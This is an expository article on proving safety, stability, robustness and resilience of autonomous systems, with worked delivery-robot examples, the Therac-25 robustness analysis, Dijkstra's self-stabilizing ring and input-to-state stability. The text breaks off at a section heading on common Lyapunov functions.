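# Guarantees of robust, stable behaviour for autonomous systems in fast-changing environments

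## What a stability guarantee says, and what it assumes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal and works out how to reach it with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Self-driving cars, drones, undersea vehicles and delivery robots are examples. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a robot arm in an assembly plant does not qualify, because the plant's operators control what the arm can encounter and can therefore predict everything it does.

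A guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour that engineers derive from a proof or a computation, and that events could still refute. For example, a guarantee might be that a robot never leaves the pavement, or that it returns to its path after a push. The mathematics for such claims comes from control theory and computer science. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov wrote his dissertation on the stability of motion in 1892, and engineers began using it widely during the Cold War, for aerospace guidance. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced a notion of safety for programs in 1977. Control theorists describe a system by equations of motion and computer scientists by a list of possible steps, and a robot on a pavement needs both descriptions.

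### The closed loop

A parcel delivery robot might have three modes: drive, slow and stop. Its discrete behaviour forms a transition system. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) defines such a system by a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a transition relation. The relation is a set of triples (q, a, q′), each meaning that action a can take the system from state q to q′.

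Two actions are enough for the robot. "Closer" means a person has come one stage nearer, and "leave" means the person has gone. The controller starts in drive. On "closer" it moves down one mode, from drive to slow or from slow to stop, and on "leave" it returns to drive.

The environment is everything outside the controller that affects the next state, which here means the pavement and the people on it. It is also a transition system, with the states clear, near and blocked. "Closer" moves it from clear to near and from near to blocked, and "leave" moves it back to clear.

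The controller and its environment together form the closed loop. Each state of the loop pairs a controller mode with a condition of the pavement, and an action that both sides share changes both parts at once. Three modes and three conditions give nine pairs, but from (drive, clear) the loop can reach only two others, (slow, near) and (stop, blocked). Going through these three pairs confirms the requirement that the robot stand still whenever a person blocks its way. Examining the controller alone would not show this, because it has a slow mode and people do sometimes block the pavement, and only the combined loop rules out both happening at once.

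Within each mode the robot moves continuously. Let x be its distance in metres from the centre line of the pavement, positive on the left and negative on the right, and let ẋ be the rate at which x changes. In drive mode the steering obeys ẋ = −0.5x, so a robot one metre off the line moves back at half a metre per second. In slow mode the law is ẋ = −0.2x, and in stop mode it is ẋ = 0. The robot is a switched system because it has several laws of motion and a signal that picks the active one at each moment. A hybrid system also includes discrete jumps, with rules for what triggers them and how they change the state. For example, the robot might change from drive to slow when the gap to a person falls below three metres, and contact with its bumper might set its speed to zero at once.

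### Safety and stability

"Safe", "stable", "robust" and "resilient" have different formal definitions, although people use the words almost interchangeably. A system can have one of these properties and lack another.

Safety means that a system which starts inside a set S of permitted states never leaves it:

x(0) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0.

A set with this property is an invariant set. If the pavement is two metres wide, S contains every x between −1 and 1. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the standard test for invariance back to Nagumo in the 1940s. For a set with a smooth boundary, the test only needs to check the motion on the boundary. At x = 1 the drive mode gives ẋ = −0.5, and at x = −1 it gives ẋ = 0.5. Both velocities point inwards, so the robot stays on the pavement.

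Stability concerns what becomes of small disturbances around a resting point, here x = 0. In Lyapunov's sense the point is stable if the robot stays as close to it as anyone may demand, provided that it starts close enough:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ ⇒ |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

Asymptotic stability also requires that x(t) → 0, so that the disturbance dies out. For example, if someone nudges the robot five centimetres to the side while it is standing in stop mode, it stays there, which satisfies Lyapunov's condition but not the asymptotic one.

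Lyapunov's method proves stability without solving the equation of motion. It needs a function V of the state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. For the robot in drive mode, V = x² works. Its rate of change is 2x·ẋ = 2x·(−0.5x) = −x², which is negative everywhere except at the centre line. A robot that starts one metre off has V = 1. It is 0.61 metres off after one second (V = 0.37), 0.37 metres off after two (V = 0.14), and 0.14 metres off after four (V = 0.02). The proof uses only the sign of the rate of change, not these numbers, so the method also works on equations that nobody can solve. It is difficult to apply because there is no general recipe for finding V.

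The same V falls in slow mode and stays constant in stop mode, so the robot can switch among its modes in any order without becoming unstable. This works because there is only one variable. With two or more, switching between individually stable modes can make the state diverge, unless the system stays in each mode for a minimum time, called a dwell time.

Now suppose a software fault steers the robot away from the centre line, while an edge sensor cancels this push as the robot nears the kerb. The law becomes ẋ = 0.5x(1 − x²). The sideways motion is zero at the kerb, so the robot never leaves the pavement and is safe. It is also unstable, because an offset of one centimetre grows to 83 centimetres within ten seconds.

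A stable system can still be unsafe. Let s be the robot's distance to the customer's door, with ṡ = −0.5s. The door is an asymptotically stable resting point, and the robot approaches it from any starting point. But if a cellar hatch is open three metres before the door, a robot that starts ten metres away drives into the hatch.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable set is necessarily invariant. This is consistent with the example, because the stable set there is the door, where the robot does stay, while the safe set is the pavement without the hatch. A Lyapunov function V can also be used to show safety. Since V never rises, the robot cannot leave any region of the form V ≤ c, so if such a region lies wholly inside the safe set, the robot is safe from every starting point in it. Ames and colleagues regard this condition as too strict for general use,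 because it also makes every smaller region of the same form invariant. A delivery robot has to be free to move about within the pavement, for example to get round people.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness means that a property continues to hold when the environment or the model deviates by a stated amount. Meira-Góes and colleagues write E for the environment, C for the controller and P for the required property, and treat a deviation d as a set of extra transitions that turns E into E_d. The controller is robust to d if

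E_d/C ⊨ P,

in words: the closed loop of C with the deviated environment still satisfies P. Suppose that a person steps out from behind a parked van, so that one "closer" takes the pavement from clear straight to blocked. The controller goes down one mode as usual and the loop arrives at (slow, blocked), with the robot still rolling towards the person. The controller is safe in the original environment and not robust to this one extra transition.

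For the continuous part, the deviation could be a sideways push w from wind or a sloping surface, which changes the law in drive mode to ẋ = −0.5x + w. The robot stays on the pavement as long as w never exceeds 0.5 metres per second in either direction, because the steering at the kerb can still cancel a push of that size. Convergence to the centre line is far more fragile, because even a small steady push prevents it. A push of 0.1 metres per second, for example, makes the robot settle 20 centimetres off the line. Calling a controller robust therefore means little without saying which property survives and how large a deviation it survives.

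Resilience allows the property to fail for a time and requires the system to recover it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the idea an exact form for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. For a property φ, a deadline α and a duration β, they require

¬φ until G_β φ, with the switch no later than α,

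where G_β φ means that φ holds throughout the following period β. If a cyclist knocks the robot half a metre beyond the kerb and the steering still works there, the robot is back on the pavement after 0.8 seconds. It has violated safety and, with a deadline of five seconds and a duration of sixty, satisfied resilience, provided that nothing knocks it off again within the minute.

Only the first recovery counts. A robot that returns to the pavement after two seconds, rolls off again at three and comes back for good at four fails the test, even though that final return is within the deadline. Chen and colleagues define it this way so that each violation has a single recovery time and a single length of good behaviour after it. *Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) has a comparable condition for discrete systems that counts events. Some number of events after a fault, the system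 must reach a state from which it can do only what it could have done without the fault. The incident at the van meets the core of that condition because the next "leave" returns the loop to (drive, clear), but the robot may reach the person before that happens.

The literature has not settled on this vocabulary, as Chen and colleagues note. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses "resilience" for the largest disturbance under which a requirement still holds, which is a measure of robustness in the sense above. In *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025), robustness covers variation within a set that bounds the uncertainty, while resilience often implies recovery from extreme or unforeseen events. This distinction is more helpful here because engineers prove the two properties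 by different methods.

### How the environment can change

The push w is a bounded disturbance, which means the designer does not know its value at any moment but knows a limit it never exceeds. The bound of 0.5 metres per second restricts only the size of the push, so the guarantee that the robot stays on the pavement holds even if the wind changes direction ten times a second.

Another kind of change is a switch between known modes, where the model includes the law for each mode but the designer cannot choose when the switch happens. For example, wet leaves might weaken the steering from ẋ = −0.5x to ẋ = −0.1x. On leaves, the robot can withstand a push of only 0.1 metres per second, a fifth of the dry figure, and it takes seven seconds instead of 1.4 to halve an offset. How fast conditions change begins to matter here, especially if the controller must detect the leaves before it can respond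 to them.

Other changes are not in the model at all. The pedestrian behind the van was one of these until the designer added that transition. It then became an ordinary event, which a controller that goes straight from drive to stop can handle, although that controller also halts whenever anyone comes near. Whether a change belongs to this group therefore depends on the model as much as on the street. Leahy and colleagues call such changes "unknown unknowns", which arise when engineers deploy the system somewhere other than the place they designed it for, when the place changes over time, or when the system itself changes it. They argue that modelling an unknown aspect of the environment is inherently impossible, and that the designer can only fall back on expectations about what might happen.

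### From the model to the street

Everything proved so far is true of a few equations and a list of triples. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, who collected the assumptions behind 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, call such a result an abstract guarantee. It is a property of a model together with the material that went into the design, such as training data and calibration logs. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in its real environment. An assumption connects the two, and in slightly simplified notation their formula reads:

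Ĝ(model, design data) ∧ A(system, environment, model, design data) ⇒ G(system, environment).

If the abstract guarantee Ĝ is true of the model, and the assumption A is true of the model and the world together, then the operational guarantee G is true of the deployed machine. For the robot, Ĝ is the proof that it stays within a metre of the centre line under any push of up to 0.5 metres per second. A includes the claims that no stronger push occurs on this street, that the wheels grip as they do in the model, and that the camera locates the centre line correctly. If the camera places the line 1.2 metres too far to the left, A is false, and the robot will converge on the gutter even though Ĝ is still true of the model.

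A false assumption does not make the guarantee false. The robot may still stay on the pavement by luck, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it to. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could turn out either true or false, so they discarded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which nothing could violate. One assumption that passes their test is the absence of distribution shift, meaning that the data a system meets in operation follow the same probability distribution as the data used to design it.

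### Four answers to a changing environment

Some engineers fix the controller and prove, before deployment, a margin within which the required property holds. Others let the controller change with conditions, so that the robot would estimate its grip and steer harder on leaves. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction: a robust system withstands uncertainty without changing its decisions, while an adaptable one changes them. A third approach accepts a main controller that nobody can verify, perhaps a neural network, and adds a runtime monitor that hands control to a simple, proven fallback when danger approaches. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) treats this as a basic form of resilience, in which the system detects that risk has reached a specified level and acts to reduce it. Other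 approaches guarantee the property only with a stated probability. For nonlinear systems, *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* approximates the tolerable disturbance with a probabilistic guarantee.

Advocates of these approaches disagree about how much change any controller can handle, which guarantees a computer can establish in a reasonable time, and how often the assumptions hold outside the laboratory. The most recent dispute is about whether any of these approaches can apply to general-purpose AI agents, for which nobody has a list of states or an equation of motion.

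## Proving in advance how far a discrete environment may deviate

Engineers who settle a controller's design before deployment must find out how far the environment can deviate from their model before the required property fails. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, observe that aerospace and civil engineers analyse such deviations routinely, while software engineering seems to lack a standard notion of robustness. Ordinary verification checks whether a property holds under one model of the environment. They want designers to compute every deviation under which it still holds, so that designers can compare two designs that both pass ordinary verification, or see which of two requirements would fail with less deviation.

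In their version, a deviation is a set of traces (sequences of actions), and a machine's robustness is the largest set of traces that the environment could add to its normal behaviour without causing a violation. Meira-Góes and colleagues use added transitions instead, so the result also shows where in the environment the deviation occurs.

### The robustness set Δ

The delivery robot example is small enough to work through by hand. Its environment has three states and two actions, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible transitions. The model contains four of them, so a deviation can add any of the other fourteen. Suppose that another "closer" in stop mode leaves the robot in stop mode, and that "leave" always returns it to drive mode. As before, the robot must stand still whenever someone blocks its way.

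Seven of the fourteen break the requirement on their own. One is the incident at the van, where the pavement goes straight from clear to blocked. In three others, a "leave" ends in blocked while the robot returns to drive. This can happen, for example, when one of two people walks away and the other stays put. In the last three, a "leave" ends in near. These do no immediate harm, but they leave the robot in drive with someone near, and the next "closer" brings it down only to slow, with the pavement already blocked.

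The robot tolerates the other seven transitions, whether all of them are added or any subset. A typical one is a false alarm, where the pavement is still clear after a "closer". With just these seven added, the pavement becomes near only through a "closer", and by then the robot has already left drive mode.

Meira-Góes and colleagues define Δ as the set of the largest tolerable deviations. Every member d of Δ satisfies E_d/C ⊨ P, every tolerable deviation lies inside some member, and no member lies inside another. The designer may also set a constraint that every deviated environment must satisfy, which excludes deviations that are physically impossible or of no interest.

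Δ has one member for the robot, but it can have several. In the paper's running example, the property allows an action *a* to happen at most twice, and Δ contains three deviations. Each is safe alone, but merging any two would make a third occurrence of *a* possible.

Δ is unique. Suppose two different collections met the conditions, and a deviation d belonged to the first but not the second. The second would then contain a larger deviation d′ that includes d. Since d′ is tolerable, the first would contain either d′ or a deviation that includes it. In both cases d would lie inside another member of the first collection, which the definition forbids.

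Δ can also be used to compare controllers. A robot that switches directly from drive mode to stop mode tolerates eleven of the fourteen extra transitions, including all seven that the previous robot tolerates, so it is strictly more robust. A robot that never leaves stop mode tolerates all fourteen. Because Δ measures only safety, maximising it with no other requirement would produce a robot that does nothing.

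Δ suits fast-changing environments because the added transitions may occur at any time, in any order and any number of times. A pavement that switches between clear and near ten times a minute is no harder for the robot than one that rarely switches. This depends on the model's assumption that the robot changes mode at the same instant as the person moves. If changing mode takes time, the designer has to include the delay as a separate step.

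### Computing Δ

Checking every set of extra transitions separately is feasible only for tiny models, because the number of sets grows exponentially. Meira-Góes and colleagues turn the task into controller synthesis, the standard problem of building a controller that keeps a system away from bad states. They first give the environment all conceivable transitions, then look for an imaginary "meta-controller" that keeps the closed loop safe by disabling some of the added ones. It may not disable the original transitions, which are part of the environment's normal behaviour.

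For the robot, the enlarged loop has nine pairs of mode and pavement. Two of them, (drive, blocked) and (slow, blocked), violate the requirement. The pair (drive, near) must also be excluded, because the original transition "closer" leads from it to (slow, blocked) and the meta-controller cannot prevent that. The remaining six pairs are safe as long as no added transition leads out of this set. The same seven added transitions as before can lead out of it, and removing them leaves the largest tolerable deviation.

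In general, the algorithm repeats this for different subsets of the safe pairs. Two added transitions may be dangerous only in combination, so the designer can keep either but not both, and using different subsets reveals these alternatives.

### Therac-25 and Therac-20

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, several of them fatal. It could fire electrons or X-rays. The X-ray beam was far more intense, so a turntable first had to rotate a component called the flattener into its path. Meira-Góes and colleagues write the safety property as

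G(XFIRED → FLATMODE),

in words: at all times, if the machine has just fired an X-ray, the turntable is in the flattener position. Their model of the machine combines a terminal, a beam emitter and the turntable. The environment is the nurse, who types "x" or "e" to choose the beam, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire.

With this nurse, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy the property. Ordinary verification therefore does not distinguish them, although only the Therac-25 became known for injuring and killing patients. Their robustness sets do differ. The largest deviation that the Therac-25 tolerates has 21 transitions, compared with 26 for the Therac-20, and the Therac-20 tolerates every deviation that the Therac-25 does. Both machines still satisfy the property if the nurse presses "enter" or the "up" arrow repeatedly after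 choosing a beam. Only the Therac-20 still satisfies it if the nurse types "e" by mistake, goes back with the "up" arrow and types "x".

If the nurse makes this correction on the Therac-25 and presses "enter" and "b" before the turntable has rotated the flattener into place, the machine fires an unflattened X-ray at the patient. This bug caused real overdoses. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam until the flattener was in position, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 because of their cost. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the terminal software so that, once the "beam ready" message appears, it ignores all keys until the turntable is in place. By the tool's measure, the repaired Therac-25 was exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

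The case is persuasive because nobody had to specify which mistake the tool should look for. But it is a reconstruction, with a model based on a published investigation of the accidents. The tool finds the race because the model treats the turntable's rotation as a separate step that key presses can overtake. A designer who had modelled the rotation as instantaneous would have missed it.

In another case study, a pump that lets patients control their own pain medication tolerates a nurse who changes the settings before treatment, but no deviation in which someone unexpectedly unplugs it. An electronic voting machine, also studied, fails if a voter leaves the booth without confirming, because a corrupt official can then go in and change the vote, a fraud that has happened in the United States. Meira-Góes and colleagues expected the machine to be more robust if they dropped the requirement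 that the official never select a candidate and required only that the official never confirm a vote, but Δ was the same in both cases. An official who gets as far as confirming can also select, so the machine has no further safeguard, and they suggest asking for the password again at confirmation.

### Which deviations can happen

Most conceivable transitions are physically impossible. For example, a machine tool cannot deliver a part that never arrived. It takes a designer a long time to state all such facts as formal constraints. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model, which takes the transition systems and a description of the equipment and lists the deviations it classifies as feasible. A conventional algorithm then computes the robustness set over that list.

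For the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 proposed nine transitions out of 64, and the algorithm found the machine robust to seven of them. The machine tolerates repeated presses of "enter" but fails when the operator selects electron mode by mistake, which agrees with the earlier analysis. However, when the researchers inspected the proposed transitions, they judged only six of GPT-5.2's nine to be feasible, and only eight of the 21 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed.

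Omissions are more serious than infeasible proposals, which only waste computing time. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 listed 16 transitions, of which 10 were feasible. Claude listed 168, of which 60 were feasible, and the two lists had only five in common. The analysis based on GPT-5.2's list therefore missed 55 feasible deviations that Claude had listed, while the algorithm did not finish within 24 hours on Claude's list. The symbolic computation is correct for any list it receives, but the guarantee is only as complete as the language model's list.

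A deviation can also change the probability of a transition. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets each probability in a model vary by a stated amount. With a margin of 0.05, a probability of 0.5 can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. In the paper's example, two companies discharge wastewater into a river. When both discharge in the original model, the water quality always drops from high to normal. Within the margin, it may sometimes drop from high to low, so a small numerical error has the same effect as an extra transition.

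### From safety to recovery

Δ covers only added transitions because removing one from the environment can never make a safe system unsafe. A removal can, however, prevent the system from completing its task. If the person in front of the robot never leaves, the loop stays safely in (stop, blocked) for ever, but the robot never delivers the parcel. *Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) calls a set of deletions robust if every state still has at least one path to a goal state that avoids the deleted transitions. With (drive, clear) as the goal, deleting the "leave" transition from blocked is not robust, because the robot could never get from (stop, blocked) to the goal. Deleting the "leave" transition from near to clear is robust, because the person may still come closer and leave later.

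Δ has nothing to offer either once the property has failed. When the person steps out from behind the van, the deviation is outside Δ, and the analysis ends there, whether the robot recovers at the next event or never. Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, include what happens afterwards. They combine robustness notions for discrete and continuous systems into one with two aims: a bounded disturbance should have a bounded effect, and the effect of a sporadic disturbance should disappear over time. If d(s) is the size of the disturbance at time s and e(t) the size of its effect at time t, one way to write both aims together is

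e(t) ≤ max over s ≤ t of β(d(s), t − s),

where β grows with the size of the disturbance and shrinks to zero as time passes.

At the van, the person skips one stage (d = 1), so the robot is one mode too fast (e = 1). The next "leave" reduces the effect to zero. A different robot might judge how crowded the pavement is by counting people in and out of its camera's view. If it misses one departure, its count stays one too high for the rest of the day. The effect is bounded but never fades, so this robot fails the second aim.

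The inequality needs numbers for d and e, and for many discrete systems nobody knows how to choose them. For example, it is unclear how large a disturbance a wrong key press is. *Being Correct Is Not Enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for these numbers by using robust linear temporal logic. Designers usually write a specification as an implication of the form "if the environment always satisfies p, the system always satisfies q". In ordinary logic, an implication with a false premise is true, so if the environment violates p even once, the system may behave arbitrarily from then on and still meet its specification.

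Robust linear temporal logic replaces true and false with five values. Each value consists of four bits, which record whether a property p holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. An implication from an assumption to a guarantee is fully true if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's.

| How often the environment satisfies p | Value of "always p" | What the system still owes |
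|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1111 | q at every step |
| At all but finitely many steps | 0111 | q at all but finitely many steps |
| Infinitely often, with infinitely many failures | 0011 | q infinitely often |
| At least once, but only finitely often | 0001 | q at least once |
| Never | 0000 | Nothing |

The designer writes the same formula as before and supplies no measure of distance. The extra computation is moderate. For a large class of formulas of length n, the automaton that checks them has at most on the order of 3ⁿ states, compared with 2ⁿ in ordinary logic. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from what a system does to what it could do. In its example, an office robot must always be able to return to its dock in one step, assuming nobody visits the dock. If people visit it a few times and then stop, the robot must, from some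 point on, be able to return from anywhere.

These grades are coarse because the logic distinguishes only between no violations, finitely many and infinitely many, so one violation gets the same value as a million. It also sets no deadline for recovery. If the environment keeps changing, the assumption will typically fail again and again (the 0011 row). The system then only has to satisfy q infinitely often, so a delivery robot could meet the specification and still hit someone every day.

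### Self-stabilization

Edsger Dijkstra (1974) studied recovery in its most demanding form in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*. He considered machines that share no memory and can read only their neighbours' states. Some states of the whole system are legitimate, and every move from a legitimate state leads to another, so the legitimate states form an invariant set. He called the system self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves from any starting state, regardless of the order in which the machines move. The designer needs no list of deviations, because recovery does not depend on what caused the disturbance.

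His simplest construction is a ring. Suppose four delivery robots, numbered 0 to 3, share a charging point, and only the robot whose turn it is may use it. Each robot stores a number S between 0 and 3 and can read the number L of the robot to its left. The left neighbour of robot 0 is robot 3. The rules are:

Robot 0: if L = S, it is my turn; to pass it on, set S to (S + 1) mod 4.

Robots 1, 2 and 3: if L ≠ S, it is my turn; to pass it on, set S to L.

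A state is legitimate if exactly one robot has a turn. Now let a fault scramble all the numbers. One possible course of events is this:

| Move | Numbers of robots 0, 1, 2, 3 | Robots that have a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Robot 3 copies | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Robot 2 copies | 1, 3, 3, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Robot 1 copies | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Robot 3 copies | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 |
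| Robot 2 copies | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 3 |
| Robot 3 copies | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Robot 0 adds one | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

After four moves there is a single turn, which then keeps travelling round the ring. Dijkstra left the proof to the reader. Robots 1 to 3 only copy, so new numbers enter the ring through robot 0 alone. The other three robots hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers is missing among them. Robot 0 cannot stay idle forever, because the others run out of things to copy, so it eventually reaches the missing number. It then has to wait until the other three have copied that number, at which point all four numbers are equal and only robot 0 has a turn. A larger ring needs at least as many possible numbers as robots. Robot 0 also has to follow a different rule from the rest, and Dijkstra described the discovery that the machines could not all be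 identical as the crucial one.

Self-stabilization guarantees nothing about behaviour before convergence. In the first four rows of the table, two or three robots treat the charging point as theirs, and they may collide there. Δ and self-stabilization are therefore complementary, because Δ protects the property against a limited set of deviations, while self-stabilization restores it after any disturbance.

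### When the disturbances do not stop

The larger difficulty is that convergence takes time, and another fault may arrive before it finishes. If something scrambles the four robots' numbers again after every third move, the ring can return to 1, 3, 0, 2 each time and never reach a state where exactly one robot has the turn. The guarantee must therefore assume that the faults at some point pause for longer than the ring takes to converge. *Expressivity of Time-Varying Graphs and the Power of Waiting in Dynamic Networks* (2012) notes that for some networks this pause never comes. Among moving vehicles or satellites in low orbit, links appear and disappear all the time, and the network may be disconnected at every instant.

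Superstabilization, a refinement from the 1990s, answers part of this objection. A superstabilizing system is self-stabilizing, and if a single link or machine appears or disappears while the system is in a legitimate state, it recovers quickly, typically within a number of rounds that does not grow with the network. Throughout the recovery, it also satisfies a weaker safety condition called the passage predicate. For example, a network that routes messages along the tree of links with the lowest total weight might keep some tree connecting all its members while it computes the new best one, so messages still arrive, though by a detour.

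For the charging robots, a natural passage predicate is that no two of them have a turn at once. Suppose the numbers are 1, 1, 3, 3, so that only robot 2 has a turn, and a fifth robot joins between robots 2 and 3. If it arrives with the number 0, the numbers become 1, 1, 3, 0, 3 and three robots have a turn. If it first copies its left neighbour, they become 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and robot 2 is still the only one with a turn. This extra rule for newcomers preserves the predicate, provided the designer chose a range of numbers wide enough for five robots from the start.

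This works because the ring was in a legitimate state when the newcomer arrived. If a fault has just scrambled the numbers, copying a neighbour's number does not help, and the robots must again wait for convergence. Later work on gradual stabilization allows not just one change but a burst of several, up to a number fixed in advance. Both refinements shorten the quiet period the system needs between disturbances but do not remove it. In a network that changes at every instant, the system may never reach the legitimate state that the stronger guarantees require.

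## Proving in advance that disturbances and mode changes do no harm

Self-stabilizing systems need a pause between faults, but wind may push a delivery robot all day. In a system with continuous motion, even a disturbance that never stops can have a limited effect, and engineers can prove this before deployment by bounding the effect in terms of the disturbance's size. Sudden changes in the law of motion itself, such as when the robot drives from dry paving onto wet leaves, require a different kind of proof.

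### Input-to-state stability

A system is input-to-state stable if, for every starting point and every bounded disturbance w,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the largest size that the disturbance has reached so far. The function β grows with the initial offset and shrinks to zero as time passes. The function γ grows with the disturbance and is zero if there is none. In words: the effect of the starting point dies out, and the state ends up within a distance of the resting point that depends only on the largest disturbance. Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, credits Eduardo Sontag with introducing the property in 1989.

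For the robot in drive mode, with ẋ = −0.5x + w, the bound is

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−0.5t)·|x(0)| + 2‖w‖.

If the robot starts one metre off the line and the wind never pushes it by more than 0.1 metres per second, it will be within 28 centimetres of the line after five seconds and eventually within about 20. Like the earlier guarantee for the kerb, this one depends only on the size of the push, not on how fast it changes.

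A system is input-to-state stable if it has a Lyapunov function that falls whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. V = x² works here, because its rate of change is −x² + 2xw, which is at most −½x² + 2w². V therefore falls whenever the offset x is more than twice the push w in size. Sontag reports in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that every input-to-state stable system has such a function, so in principle this method can prove the property for any system that has it.

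Input-to-state stability also lets engineers build a proof about a system from proofs about its components. Suppose glare disturbs the robot's camera and the camera's error disturbs the steering. If both components are input-to-state stable, so is the chain, and limited glare causes a limited offset. When components disturb each other, the small-gain theorem adds the condition that a disturbance must shrink as it travels around the loop. For example, if two robots travel side by side and each responds to the other's shift by moving half as far, a shift of 10 centimetres comes back as 2.5 and dies out. If each moved twice as far as the other, the shift would come back as 40 centimetres and keep growing.

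Even if a system is asymptotically stable without disturbances, a bounded disturbance can still push it arbitrarily far off. Suppose the steering has limited power, so that ẋ = −arctan(x) + w. In still air the robot returns to the line from any distance. But the arctangent stays below π/2, about 1.57, so a steady push of two metres per second drives the robot away without limit. Sontag gives this equation as a counterexample, along with a robot arm that turns and extends. A standard controller brings the arm to any fixed target, but some targets that move within a bounded range make the arm resonate, and its motion then grows without bound. A designer who tested only fixed targets would miss this. Both systems have a weaker property, which limits the effect of a disturbance whose total over time is finite, such as a single gust, but gives no guarantee against wind that never stops.

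A similar inequality gives a deadline for recovery. Bychkov (2026), in *Lyapunov-based analysis of functional stability for edge computing systems*, uses it for computing services that run on small servers close to their users. If V̇ ≤ −kV + ρ, and the system is within its permitted region whenever V ≤ c, then it recovers from any worse state within

T ≤ (1/k) · ln[(V(0) − ρ/k) / (c − ρ/k)],

provided that c > ρ/k. Suppose a cyclist knocks the robot half a metre beyond the kerb while the wind pushes it by up to 0.1 metres per second. With V = x², this gives k = 0.5, ρ = 0.02, c = 1 and V(0) = 2.25, so the robot is back on the pavement within 1.7 seconds. Solving the equation of motion for the worst push gives just under one second. The bound is cautious, but engineers can compute it without that solution.

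### Optimal controllers without a margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is an optimal control method for linear systems with random noise. It estimates the state from noisy measurements and applies the feedback that minimises a weighted sum of the expected squared error and squared control effort. If the controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal feedback has a guaranteed stability margin, and the loop stays stable even if the motor delivers little more than half of the commanded effect.

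*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no stability margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

His counterexample has two state variables and one motor. Let m be the motor's true strength divided by its strength in the model. The loop is unstable whenever

m > 1 + 1/(d·f),

where d and f depend on the assumed noise and on the weights in the cost, and both are always greater than 4. A motor 6.25 percent stronger than the model predicts is therefore enough to destabilise the loop for any choice of weights. If d and f are both 10, one percent is enough. The margin gets worse when the designer assumes stronger noise or penalises control effort less, although engineers had often regarded both as ways to make a design less sensitive.

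An LQG controller is optimal for one model, and its cost function doesn't account for errors in that model. Many LQG designs have good stability margins in practice, but designers have to check each one.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

Wind changes the push on the robot, while wet leaves change how it responds to its own steering. To see what such changes can do, let x be the robot's offset from the line and y its heading error, both in suitable units, and update them once a second:

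Paving: new x = 0.5x + 2y, new y = 0.5y.

Leaves: new x = 0.5x, new y = 2x + 0.5y.

The paving mode has matrix A₁, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the leaves mode has its transpose, A₂. A heading error carries the robot sideways on paving, while on leaves a sideways offset makes the steering turn the robot too far.

Each mode is stable. If the robot starts on paving with x = 0 and y = 1, its offset in successive seconds is 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.63, and then shrinks to zero. If instead the surface changes every second, (x, y) goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). The size of the state, √(x² + y²), grows almost twentyfold in four seconds. This happens because an error on either surface grows before it shrinks, and the surface changes each time while the error is still growing.

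After k seconds on paving, the matrix is

A₁ᵏ = 0.5ᵏ × the matrix with rows (1, 4k) and (0, 1).

The entry 4k grows steadily while 0.5ᵏ halves every second, so the halving outweighs the growth if the robot stays long enough. The matrix norm is the largest factor by which one stay can multiply the size of the state.

| Seconds in each mode | Largest factor for one stay | Largest factor for paving and leaves together |
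|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.004 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

If the system stays in each mode for four seconds, the state still grows slightly from cycle to cycle. A stay of five seconds or more reduces the state to at most 63 percent of its initial size, whatever the initial state. Every switching pattern with stays of at least five seconds therefore converges, so five seconds is a sufficient dwell time for this pair of modes.

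### A common Lyapunov function

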